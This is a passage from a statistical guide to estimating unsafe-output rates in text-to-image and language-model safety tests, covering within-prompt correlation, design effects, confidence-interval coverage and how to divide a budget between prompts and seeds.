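An older test of image models provides enough detail to estimate ρ. In *Prompting4Debugging*, Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used an automated tool to find prompts that produced nudity in versions of Stable Diffusion with safety measures. Each prompt had succeeded with one particular seed. To see whether success depended on that seed, they generated images from each prompt with ten other random seeds and counted the unsafe ones.

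They report the average count and its standard deviation for each model, but not ρ. The last column below gives estimates of ρ for one of their two sets of prompts, calculated from those two numbers using the analysis of variance.

| Safety measure | Average unsafe images out of 10 | Standard deviation | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept erased by further training (ESD) | 7.42 | 2.77 | 0.34 |
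| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum setting | 9.57 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong setting | 9.81 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Negative prompt | 7.73 | 2.76 | 0.37 |

Their other set of prompts gives values of ρ from 0.18 to 0.37. Chin and colleagues conclude that the prompts have low sensitivity to the seed, which is fair for the two settings where more than 95% of the images were unsafe. ρ can be low even when almost every seed gives the same verdict. The tool had selected prompts that fail, so nearly all of them had a high probability of producing unsafe images and they differed little from one another.

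*Towards Seed-Robust Safety Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (ICML 2026) argues that existing defences work much better with some seeds than with others, because one malicious prompt can lead to many different harmful images. Its training method lowers the attack success rate "at the seed level" to 6.2%, from 11.1% with the best earlier methods. These rates do not separate the variation between seeds from the variation between prompts.

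The most detailed evidence on seeds comes from language models. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. A judge model labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

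Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers, which varied in both temperature and seed. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the highest setting, 13% to 24% did so across five seeds. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely word and the seed should not matter, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes this to small differences in GPU arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

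These flip rates rise with the number of seeds, as any-hit rates do, and are not estimates of ρ. Larsen's figures allow a rough estimate of ρ for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature 1.0. The share of flipped requests and the average agreement among the five labels imply that two answers to the same request had different labels 12% to 14% of the time. The model's overall refusal rate of 79% suggests that two answers to different requests would have different labels about a third of the time. The pair calculation then gives a ρ of about 0.6, though the overall refusal rate includes answers at other temperatures.

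Larsen concludes that testing each request once is not enough for a reliable safety assessment. The conclusion holds for judging how the model treats a particular request, since a single answer from Llama at temperature 1.0 matched the most common label only 90.3% of the time. It does not hold for estimating an overall rate, because one answer to each of many requests gives an unbiased estimate. Answers that happen to be safe and answers that happen to be unsafe balance out on average.

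### When a seed affects many prompts at once

The analysis of variance assumes that no seed has an effect common to all prompts. This may fail if the tester uses the same K seeds for every prompt, because some starting noise might make nudity more likely in many pictures. Liljequist and colleagues call such an effect a bias, a systematic error common to all the measurements in one column of the table, such as those from a rater who tends to score everyone too high. They show that the one-way formula is then invalid because it counts the common effect as noise within prompts and subtracts too much. A first check is to calculate the unsafe rate for each seed and see whether the rates differ by more than chance would explain.

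Figures from Friedrich and colleagues might seem to show a large effect of this kind. They trained five copies of each of two models, changing only the training seed, and generated 10,000 images from every copy with each of five generation seeds. For the model trained on unfiltered data, the unsafe rates ranged from 20.6% to 22.9%, and they attribute 50% of the variance to the generation seed and 6% to the training seed. For the model trained on filtered data, the rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, and they attribute 23% of the variance to the generation seed and 55% to the training seed.

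The rate for one copy of the filtered model rose from 11.4% to 19.6% when only the generation seed changed. If the verdicts were independent, the standard error of a rate based on 10,000 images would be at most about 0.4 points, so chance could not explain a difference of eight points. Either the seed shifted the results for many prompts in the same direction, or the data contain an error. An error seems likely because, in the published grid for each model, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers in the same order, although they should come from different runs. The figures are therefore weak evidence for a common seed effect.

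### Why ρ does not carry over to another test

The value of ρ depends on the prompts, the model and the classifier, and changing any of them can alter it considerably. A value from a published test may therefore be wrong for a new one.

When a model is updated, knowing its new unsafe rate is not enough to adjust the old ρ. For example, a model with an unsafe rate of 20% and a ρ of 0.5 could reach a rate of 10% in two ways. If an update halves the unsafe probability of every prompt, ρ falls to 0.22. If it makes a random half of the prompts completely safe and leaves the rest unchanged, ρ rises to 0.56. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends estimating ρ separately for each treatment group in a medical trial, because ρ for yes/no outcomes depends on how common the outcome is.

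The agent tests show how much ρ can differ between models on the same questions. Mustahsan and colleagues ran 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information, 64 times each. They estimated ρ at 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-5, both with web search. ρ also varies with the set of questions. For GPT-4o, the estimates on the three difficulty levels of GAIA were 0.56, 0.66 and 0.30. With 64 runs, the missing subtraction changes these figures very little.

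ρ depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty as well as on how consistent the agent is, so their interpretation of a high ρ as a sign of consistency can mislead. An agent that gets each question right 90% of the time has a ρ of 0, while one that always succeeds on half the questions and always fails on the others has a ρ of 1. Likewise, a high ρ in a safety test does not mean that the model is safe or that the test is good.

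Selecting prompts changes ρ even if the model and the classifier stay the same. If a tester removed the 147 prompts in the 256-prompt test that never gave an unsafe image, the possible range for ρ would fall from 0.28–0.80 to 0.05–0.74. The estimate would be lower whatever the exact counts were. Some benchmarks select prompts in much this way, such as Six-CD, which according to *InGuard* keeps only prompts that have already produced unsafe images.

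The same paper shows that results depend strongly on how well the prompts match the model. For its own risky prompts, the share of flagged images ranged from 21.6% to 94% across types of harm and five image models. On pornographic prompts, its benchmark had the highest share of flagged images for four of the models. For the fifth, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, the share was 30.5%, compared with 52.8% for Ring-A-Bell, a set of prompts optimised to attack earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. The paper uses only one seed, so its data cannot show how ρ changed, but ρ is unlikely to have stayed the same when the average shifted this much.

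How often verdicts vary also depends on the type of harm. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the most common label. For Llama, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword, so the groups are approximate, but a list with more copyright requests would produce more variation within prompts.

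Classifier errors can move ρ in either direction. Errors that occur at random from image to image look like seed noise and lower it. Qu and colleagues' classifier detected 78% of unsafe images. If it missed the other 22% at random, a true unsafe rate of 20% and a true ρ of 0.5 would be measured as 15.6% and 0.37. Errors that depend on the subject can raise ρ. For example, a classifier that wrongly labels every picture of a beach as nudity adds a group of prompts that always fail. In Larsen's results, 32% of requests received more than one label with one judge and 27% with another, for the same answers from Llama.

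Many published tests already have the data to estimate ρ for their own prompts, models and classifiers. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, for example, scores every prompt on each of seven models, using ten images per prompt per model. If the paper reported how many prompts received each score for each model, readers could calculate ρ for all seven and see how much it differs between models with the same prompts and classifier.

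## How far the ordinary binomial interval is off

For a claim about new prompts, the true variance of the unsafe rate is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (K − 1)ρ. Splitting the variance between prompts and seeds gave this formula earlier. Counting pairs of images gives the same formula and shows where the extra variance comes from.

### Deriving the design effect from pairs of images

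Take two images of prompt i made with different seeds. Each is unsafe with probability p_i, and the seeds are independent, so both are unsafe with probability p_i². Over all prompts, the chance that both are unsafe is the average of p_i². If the two verdicts were unrelated, it would be μ². The difference is the covariance of the two verdicts:

covariance = average of p_i² − μ² = variance of p_i = ρμ(1 − μ)

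Dividing the covariance of two verdicts on the same prompt by μ(1 − μ), the variance of one verdict, gives a correlation of exactly ρ. This is why ρ is called a correlation even though it is defined as a share of variance.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One prompt with K images has K variances and K(K − 1) ordered pairs, so its unsafe count has variance

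μ(1 − μ)[K + K(K − 1)ρ] = Kμ(1 − μ)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Different prompts are independent, so the variances of their counts add. Adding P of them and dividing by (PK)² gives the variance of the rate:

variance with new prompts = μ(1 − μ)/(PK) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With 16 seeds, each prompt contributes 16 variance terms and 240 covariance terms. Even a ρ of 0.1 makes the covariances add 240 × 0.1 = 24 to the 16, so the design effect is 40/16 = 2.5.

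For the derivation, Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, assume only that all observations have the same variance, that two from the same cluster have covariance ρ times that variance, and that two from different clusters have zero covariance.

The formula gives sensible answers at its limits:

- If ρ is 0, the design effect is 1 and all images count as independent.
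- If ρ is 1, the design effect is K. The other K − 1 images of a prompt only repeat the first verdict, so the test is worth P images.
- If K is 1, the design effect is 1 whatever ρ is, because no two images share a prompt. The binomial interval is then right for new prompts.

### Effective sample size

The term "design effect" comes from survey research. Interviewers usually visit several households in each of a few districts, because spreading interviews over a whole country costs too much. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so these interviews give less information than interviews with the same number of scattered households. The statistician Leslie Kish coined the term in 1965 for the ratio of the variances of the two resulting estimates, according to *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a chapter by Kalton, Brick and Lê in a United Nations handbook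 on household surveys.

The effective sample size is the number of independent images that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = PK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

An effective sample size of 500 means that 500 new prompts with one image each would estimate the rate equally well. As K grows, the effective sample size approaches P/ρ but never exceeds it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured ρ for language models that rated the same item ten times. On one benchmark, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

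| Seeds per prompt (K) | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 |

The table shows the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. The interval's width grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 4 doubles the margin of error.

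The row for ten seeds applies to *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, which generates ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts. Its 47,030 images would be equivalent to about 24,800 independent ones if ρ were 0.1, and about 6,400 if ρ were 0.7.

Survey researchers mostly deal with much smaller values of ρ. Kalton and colleagues describe it as near zero for age and sex and as 0.03 to 0.05 for many other variables. Their example of a high value is access to a clinic in the village, which either all villagers have or none do. The ρ for image prompts can be closer to that high value, since many prompts never produce an unsafe image and a few always do. A tester who uses a typical ρ from the survey literature would probably correct too little for clustering.

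Tests of language models also have large design effects. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when models name individual people in their answers, has about 20 answers per prompt and a ρ of 0.258. The design effect is 5.90, so its 2,400 answers give about as much precision as 407 independent answers. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, each maintenance rule has about 45 questions. The average ρ over 30 models is 0.896 and the design effect is about 40. For a model that answers 75% of the questions correctly, accounting for clustering widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

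The formula can also be solved for ρ. Kish et al. (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, calculated the design effect from the data and then obtained an average ρ as (design effect − 1)/(K − 1), using the average cluster size for K. A reader of an image test can do the same if the paper gives a standard error that allows for clustering. The reader divides that standard error by the binomial one and squares the result to get the design effect.

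### When prompts have different numbers of images

The number of images per prompt, K, may vary because some generations fail or a filter blocks some requests. Using the average K in the formula then gives a design effect that is too small, as Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) warn in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*. A prompt with twice as many images has about four times as many pairs, so prompts with more images than average add more covariance than prompts with fewer remove.

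If k_i is the number of images for prompt i, the correct replacement for K is

K′ = (sum of k_i²) / (sum of k_i)

Kalton and colleagues give an example with five clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households and a ρ of 0.05. The average size of 20 would give a design effect of 1.95, but K′ is 26, which gives 2.25.

This correction applies to the share of all images that are unsafe, which gives more weight to prompts with more images. A tester can instead average the prompt averages, so that every prompt counts equally. The variance is then

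μ(1 − μ)/P × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × average of 1/k_i]

If half the prompts have 4 images, half have 16, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 7.3 for the share of all images and 5.8 for the average of prompt averages. If ρ is 0 instead, the share of all images has the smaller design effect, 1 compared with 1.6, because weighting prompts equally wastes some of the information from those with 16 images.

The choice of weights can also change the rate. If a filter blocks mostly the riskiest prompts, leaving them with fewer images, the unsafe share of all images will understate the unsafe rate averaged over prompts. Weighting prompts equally avoids this as long as every prompt has at least one image and the filter does not block images based on their content.

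### Recalculating the interval of the 256-prompt test

Friedrich and colleagues report an unsafe rate of 15.58%, with a binomial margin of ±1.11 points. All other numbers below are recalculated from their published figures.

The estimate of ρ lies between 0.28 and 0.80, and a beta-binomial fit gives 0.49. With the fitted value, the steps for new prompts are:

1. The design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.49 = 8.35.
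2. The effective sample size is 4,096 / 8.35, or about 490 images.
3. Multiplying the binomial standard error, 0.567 points, by √8.35, or 2.89, gives a standard error of 1.64 points.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±3.2 points.

The interval for new prompts therefore runs from about 12.4% to 18.8%, while the binomial interval runs from 14.5% to 16.7%. Rerunning the same 256 prompts with fresh seeds would give a variance of 1 − ρ, or 0.51, times the binomial variance. The binomial margin of 1.11 points would then shrink to 1.11 × √0.51, or about ±0.8 points.

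| Value of ρ | Design effect, new prompts | Effective images, new prompts | Margin, new prompts | Margin, same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 (lowest possible) | 5.2 | 788 | ±2.5 | ±0.9 |
| 0.49 (fitted) | 8.35 | 490 | ±3.2 | ±0.8 |
| 0.80 (highest possible) | 13.0 | 315 | ±4.0 | ±0.5 |

At every ρ in this range, the published ±1.11 is less than half the width needed for new prompts and too wide for the same prompts. It would be right for a test of 4,096 different prompts with one image each.

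The margins depend on an estimated ρ, but no plausible ρ would bring the margin for new prompts close to ±1.11. That would require a ρ of about 0.

Most readers of safety reports could not calculate even the ordinary binomial interval. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents from AI developers. Only one result in them included both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none of the documents described how much the trials depended on each other. Kaur recommends reporting the number of generations per prompt, ρ and the effective sample size.

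### What the effective sample size cannot do

The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval needs whole numbers of independent trials, so an effective sample size of 490.5 can't be treated as 490 actual trials. An unsafe rate of 15.58% would correspond to about 76.4 unsafe images out of 490.5. Kaur therefore advises against using an effective sample size in this interval and recommends a method that models the dependence directly.

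Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, puts the effective sample size into two approximate intervals, Wilson and Agresti-Coull, whose formulas accept fractional sample sizes. In her simulations, coverage was close to 95% if she also adjusted for the number of clusters. This is compatible with Kaur's objection, which is to the exact interval.

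Neither approach works when a test produces no unsafe images. The binomial standard error is then 0, and multiplying it by a design effect leaves it at 0. The table also contains no information about ρ. If 4,096 independent images were all safe, the 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate would be 0.07%. If ρ were 1, the same result would amount to 256 safe trials, and the bound would be 1.2%. Kaur points out that any positive ρ makes a clean result more likely at a given rate of harm, so a clean result from repeated seeds is weaker evidence of safety than one from the same number of independent images.

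### How often the interval misses the true rate

A binomial 95% interval contains the true rate when the estimate lies within 1.96 binomial standard errors of it. The true standard error is the binomial one times the square root of the design effect. With a design effect of 4, it is twice as large, so 1.96 binomial standard errors equal only 0.98 true ones. If the estimate is normally distributed around the true rate, the interval then contains that rate 67% of the time.

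| Design effect | Actual coverage of a 95% interval | False positives in a 5% test | Binomial p-value needed for a true 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 0.006 |
| 4 | 67% | 33% | 0.00009 |
| 8 | 51% | 49% | 0.00000003 |

The third column shows how often a tester would declare a significant difference from a fixed value, such as a safety limit, when the true rate equals that value. With a design effect of 8, this happens about half the time. The same figures apply when a tester compares two models on separate samples of prompts, if both tests have the same design effect.

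Anglin's simulations support this calculation. She simulated a text classifier that is right 90% of the time, on about 30 texts from each of 5 to 50 people, with a ρ of about 0.11. The unadjusted interval contained the true value only about 65% of the time, close to the 66% that the normal distribution gives for a design effect of about 4.2. This approximation is less accurate when the rate can take only a few values. In the earlier example of 100 prompts that either always or never fail, the design effect is 10 and the normal distribution gives 46%, but the exact coverage is 52%.

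If ρ is 0.49, the method used for the 256-prompt test's published interval has about 50% coverage for new prompts. Coverage ranges from 41% to 61% across the possible values of ρ.

Suppose a provider had to show that the model's unsafe rate on prompts of this kind is below 18%. The estimate is 2.42 points below that limit. This is 4.3 binomial standard errors and gives a p-value of about 0.00002, which would be very strong evidence that the rate is below the limit. With the corrected standard error, the distance is 1.5 standard errors and the p-value is 0.14, so the same images provide only weak evidence.

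Adding seeds makes the binomial interval less reliable. With a ρ of 0.49, coverage for new prompts falls from 50% at 16 seeds to about 30% at 50 seeds. The binomial interval keeps shrinking as the number of images grows, but the true uncertainty hardly falls because no new prompts are added. Adding prompts does not change the coverage, because the binomial and true standard errors shrink at the same rate. A test of 10,000 prompts with 16 seeds would give a more precise estimate but still have 50% coverage.

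For a fixed list of prompts, the binomial interval is instead too wide. With a ρ of 0.49, a 95% binomial interval contains the list's true rate 99.4% of the time. A company that uses these intervals to check each update on the same prompts would miss more real changes. If a correct test would detect a certain change 80% of the time, a test with binomial standard errors would detect it only about 52% of the time.

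### Rates and comparisons that need a different correction

The binomial formula is correct for some summaries of a test with repeated seeds. The any-hit rate, which is the share of prompts that give at least one unsafe image, has one outcome per prompt, so with new prompts it is an average of P independent trials. In the 256-prompt test, 109 prompts (42.6%) gave at least one unsafe image, and the binomial margin of ±6.1 points needs no design effect. However, the any-hit rate doesn't measure the share of images that are unsafe.

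Kaur describes a safety disclosure in which the share of harmful responses is easy to confuse with the share of prompts that produce one. Anthropic's report on its language model Claude 2 states that the company sampled five responses per prompt and that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as trials gives a valid interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The report does not count the harmful responses, so their share of all 1,640 responses is unknown. Kaur considers that share the relevant one for deployment, because users receive single responses.

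Comparisons between groups of prompts need a separate design effect for each group. A ρ estimated from nudity and violence prompts together, for example, would count any difference in failure rate between the two groups as random variation between prompts. *Who Gets Named* therefore estimates its design effects within each group, and notes that pooling would penalise large differences most.

When a test compares two models on the same prompts, a harsh prompt tends to raise both rates, so part of the variation cancels in the difference. *Who Gets Named* warns that the usual design effect would then correct in the wrong direction. The images are still not all independent, though. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* simulated experiments in which the effect of a treatment varied between clusters, and analyses that ignored this variation had false positive rates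 of about 20% to 50%. An image test has the same problem if a change to the model makes images safer for some prompts and more dangerous for others.

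## Choosing the number of prompts and the number of seeds

A tester usually has a budget of images and must decide how many prompts to spread them over. If the result is meant for new prompts, the variance of the unsafe rate is

μ(1 − μ)[ρ/P + (1 − ρ)/(PK)]

If the number of images, PK, is fixed, the second term in the brackets is the same for every plan. The first term shrinks as P grows, so the most precise plan uses as many prompts as possible, with one image each. The table shows the margins for 4,096 images, assuming the 256-prompt test's unsafe rate (15.6%) and fitted ρ (0.49).

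| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Margin, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1 | ±1.1 |
| 2,048 | 2 | ±1.4 |
| 1,024 | 4 | ±1.7 |
| 256 | 16 | ±3.2 |
| 64 | 64 | ±6.3 |

If the list stays at 256 prompts and the tester pays for more seeds, the margin for new prompts soon stops improving:

| Seeds per prompt | Margin, new prompts | Margin, same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.4 | ±3.2 |
| 4 | ±3.5 | ±1.6 |
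| 16 | ±3.2 | ±0.8 |
| Unlimited | ±3.1 | 0 |

For a claim about new prompts, 256 prompts with unlimited seeds are only as good as about 520 prompts with one image each.

People who test language models have reached the same conclusion. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives it for a fixed number of responses, assuming that more independent prompts are available at no cost. Mustahsan and colleagues advise using every available question before adding runs. In their example of 400 runs, where the variance between questions is five times the variance within questions, 100 questions with 4 runs each give a 68% lower standard error than 10 questions with 40 runs each. Their paper also recommends the binomial formula for confidence intervals, but that formula would give both plans the same standard error.

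Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the trade-off between more questions and more repeats on real runs. They compared two ways for a language model to search the web before answering a question, using about 34 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each of three plans. With 446 questions, two searches per question and one answer per search, the standard error was 1.03 points. With 298 questions and three searches each, it was 1.18. With 174 questions, two searches each and five answers per search, it was 1.54. The plan with the most questions also needed more than twice as many search requests as the plan with the fewest, and they could not tell which of those two plans gave more precision per dollar.

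### When more seeds stop helping

Miller's rule is to repeat each question until the within-question variance divided by K, the number of answers per question, is far below the between-question variance. Further answers then have little effect. In terms of ρ, K should be well above (1 − ρ)/ρ.

In his example with evenly spread chances of a correct answer, ρ is 1/3, so K should be well above 2. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. The reduction cannot exceed two thirds, because the remaining third of the variance comes from the choice of questions. In general, the limit is 1 − ρ. With a ρ of 0.49, four seeds per prompt reduce the variance by 38% and sixteen by 48%, against a limit of 51%.

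The rule is a reason to repeat prompts only when the tester cannot add new ones.

Making the output less random does not help either. Miller advises against lowering a language model's temperature to reduce noise. In a true-or-false version of his example, temperature zero makes the model always right or always wrong on each question, and the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Ning and colleagues found that temperature zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error with one answer per search went from 2.36 to 2.38 points. Similarly, an image tester who fixes one seed for all prompts gets repeatable verdicts, but the margin of error for new prompts is no narrower.

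### When a new prompt costs more than another image

One image per prompt is the best plan only if prompts are cheap. Someone has to write or find each prompt, check it and assign it to a harm category, while another image takes only computing time. Let c_p be the cost of adding a prompt and c_i the cost of generating and classifying one image. The test then costs P(c_p + Kc_i). Multiplying this by the variance gives

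μ(1 − μ)[ρc_p + (1 − ρ)c_i + ρc_iK + (1 − ρ)c_p/K]

P has cancelled out, so the best K is the same for a small budget as for a large one. Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

K = √( (c_p/c_i) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If a prompt costs 20 times as much as an image and ρ is 0.49, the formula gives √(20 × 0.51/0.49), or about 4.6, so the tester should use four or five seeds. The next table shows the cost of achieving a margin of ±2 points for new prompts with different numbers of seeds, in multiples of the price of one image.

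| Seeds per prompt | Prompts needed | Images | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,265 | 1,265 | 26,565 |
| 2 | 943 | 1,886 | 20,746 |
| 4 | 781 | 3,124 | 18,744 |
| 5 | 749 | 3,745 | 18,725 |
| 10 | 685 | 6,850 | 20,550 |
| 16 | 660 | 10,560 | 23,760 |

K does not have to be exact, since anything from 2 to 10 seeds costs at most 11% more than the best plan. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A’Hern, 2021) found the same in a medical example where enrolling a patient costs six times as much as taking a measurement. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. The study would cost 12,180 with one measurement per patient, 8,640 with three, 8,400 with four and 8,580 with five.

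Adding a prompt takes almost no extra work when the tester already has a long list of them. The formula then gives a K below 1, which in practice means one seed per prompt. This only works if the additional prompts come from the same source and are independent, so reworded copies of existing prompts don't qualify.

A tester can also cut the number of prompts too far, even when prompts are expensive. A'Hern warns that a study of 40 subjects may be too small to represent the diversity of a population, however often the researchers measure each one. Forty prompts spread over nine harm categories would leave four or five for each.

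### Estimating ρ from a pilot

The formula requires a value for ρ before the main test. The tester can draw a random sample of prompts from the planned source, run each with at least two seeds, and estimate ρ with the analysis of variance. Miller recommends estimating the variances from earlier data with many answers per question, but the analysis of variance can work with fewer.

A small pilot leaves ρ very uncertain. For normally distributed measurements and many prompts, *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* gives the standard error of the estimate as

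(1 − ρ)(1 + (K − 1)ρ) × √( 2 / (PK(K − 1)) )

For 50 prompts with four seeds each and a ρ of 0.49, this standard error is 0.07. But safe/unsafe verdicts are far from normally distributed. If unsafe probabilities vary between prompts as in the beta-binomial fit to the 256-prompt test, a similar calculation gives about 0.11. An estimate of 0.49 from a pilot of this size would be compatible with a true ρ from about 0.27 to 0.71.

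This uncertainty matters little for the choice of K. With a cost ratio of 20, the best K is about 7 if ρ is 0.27 and about 3 if ρ is 0.71, but in either case a tester who used five seeds would spend less than 4% more than with the best K. The uncertainty matters more for the number of prompts. With five seeds each, a margin of ±2 points would take about 530 prompts if ρ is 0.27 and 970 if it is 0.71. The pilot's unsafe rate is also uncertain, which widens that range.

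Ning and colleagues found that a small pilot can give unstable estimates. On the same 48 questions, their estimate of the share of variance due to questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6% when they increased the number of searches per question from two to five. They also forecast the standard error without splitting the variance, by taking the standard error from an earlier test of 96 questions and assuming that it shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. This forecast was within 3.5% of the measured standard error for all three of their plans, while a forecast from the full split was within 4.0%. An image tester can do the same by running the pilot with the K planned for the main test. If the main test has four times as many prompts as the pilot, its standard error should be about half as large.

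Testers can also treat the first part of the main test as the pilot and recalculate the number of prompts once ρ is better known. Medical researchers sometimes do this in trials that enrol whole groups of patients. Rutterford and colleagues caution that nobody knows how early in a trial the estimate of ρ is stable enough to use.

### Reasons to run many seeds

For a fixed suite of prompts, every added seed makes the estimate of the suite's unsafe rate more precise. A company with 256 prompts like those of Friedrich and colleagues would need 41 seeds per prompt to estimate that rate to within 0.5 percentage points.

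A tester could save images by giving more seeds to the prompts whose verdicts vary most. *Position* (2025), a paper about the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes a two-round plan. The tester first runs every question a few times, then divides the remaining runs in proportion to the standard deviation of each question's scores. This plan has a serious flaw for image verdicts, because a prompt that gives only safe images in the first round has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no more seeds, so its recorded rate of unsafe images stays at zero.

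Suppose a prompt has an unsafe probability of 5%, and the tester runs five seeds first and 50 more only if the verdicts differ. The recorded rate for that prompt would average about 1.5%. Most prompts in a typical list fail rarely or never, so the overall unsafe rate would probably come out too low. The tester can avoid this by running every prompt on new seeds in the second round and calculating the rate from that round alone.

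Ranking prompts from safest to most dangerous also takes repeated seeds. The share of the variance in prompt averages that reflects real differences between prompts is Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this formula, with a target of 0.8, to work out how many runs a comparison of AI agent configurations needs. Solving for K at that target gives 4(1 − ρ)/ρ, which is five seeds (rounded up) for a ρ of 0.49 but 36 for a ρ of 0.1. Reaching 0.8 makes the ranking as a whole fairly reliable, but neighbouring prompts may still be in the wrong order. A tester would need about 290 seeds per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a prompt that fails 20% of the time and one that fails 30%.

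Finding prompts that rarely fail also takes many seeds. A prompt with unsafe probability p gives at least one unsafe image in K seeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 2%, the chance of seeing a failure is 18% with ten seeds, 87% with 100 and 95% with 149. Sixteen safe images in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only an unsafe probability above 17%, so the 256-prompt test can't show more than that about any one of its 147 prompts that never failed.

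In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, 54.0% of prompts produced at least one unsafe image from FLUX.1 Dev across ten images per prompt, although only 24.7% of all images were unsafe. A single seed would on average have flagged 24.7% of the prompts, fewer than half as many as ten seeds did. Repeated seeds also showed a mixed result for SAeUron, a defence that suppresses unwanted concepts inside the model. It lowered the share of unsafe images to 21.0% but raised the share of prompts with at least one to 57.3%. SAeUron also lowered the first share and raised the second with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

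A tester needs many seeds per prompt only to learn which prompts fail. If 1,000 prompts each fail 2% of the time, generating one image per prompt will produce about 20 unsafe images, which is enough to show that rare failures exist.

### Matching the plan to the goal

| Goal | Prompts | Seeds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate for new prompts, cheap prompts | As many as possible | 1 |
| Unsafe rate for new prompts, expensive prompts | As many as the budget allows at that K | √((c_p/c_i)(1 − ρ)/ρ), often 2 to 10 |
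| Unsafe rate of a fixed suite | The whole suite | As many as the margin requires |
| Ranking prompts | Those to be ranked | At least 4(1 − ρ)/ρ |
| Finding prompts that fail with probability p | Those under suspicion | About 3/p |

A test with several goals can use more than one plan, as Friedrich and colleagues did with their 10,000-prompt and 256-prompt tests.

A tester who mainly wants a rate for new prompts can also estimate ρ with little loss of precision. With 4,096 images, the tester could run 3,696 prompts once and then run a random 400 of them again with a second seed. If each prompt counts equally, the margin on the rate grows only from ±1.11 to ±1.15 points, and the 400 pairs estimate ρ to within roughly ±0.12.

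## Computing an interval from prompt averages and by resampling

The design effect corrects a binomial interval only if the tester has a value for ρ. For a claim about new prompts, there is a simpler method that does without one. The tester takes the unsafe share of each prompt's images, a_i, and treats the P averages as the data:

standard error = (standard deviation of the a_i) / √P

This is the usual standard error of a mean, with prompts in place of images. Results for images from the same prompt can be correlated to any degree, because the method only requires the prompts to be independent, which makes their averages independent too.

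The interval calculation keeps the seed noise in the prompt averages, because repeating the test with new prompts would also mean using new seeds. Estimating ρ required subtracting that noise.

In the example with 8 prompts and 5 seeds, where 9 of the 40 images were unsafe, the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 0.377. Dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 13.3 percentage points. The binomial formula for 40 images gives 6.6 points, about half as much.

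Using P in place of PK in the binomial formula is also wrong, but it tends to make the error bars too wide. It treats each prompt as one yes/no trial, although an average of five verdicts can be 0.2 or 0.6. The formula gives 14.8 points in the example, and for the 256-prompt test the margin would be ±4.4 points instead of about ±3.2. Miller points out this problem in the report on the Llama 3 language models, which applied the binomial formula to fractional scores.

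For a fixed list of prompts, the standard error is √(W/(PK)), where W is the mean square within prompts from the analysis of variance. In the example, W is 0.0625 and the standard error is 4.0 points.

### The clustered standard error

Statistical software often offers a "clustered" standard error, which Miller recommends for language-model tests whose questions come in groups. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance of the mean. For every pair of scores in the same cluster, it then adds the product of their deviations from the overall average, divided by the square of the number of scores. If scores in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

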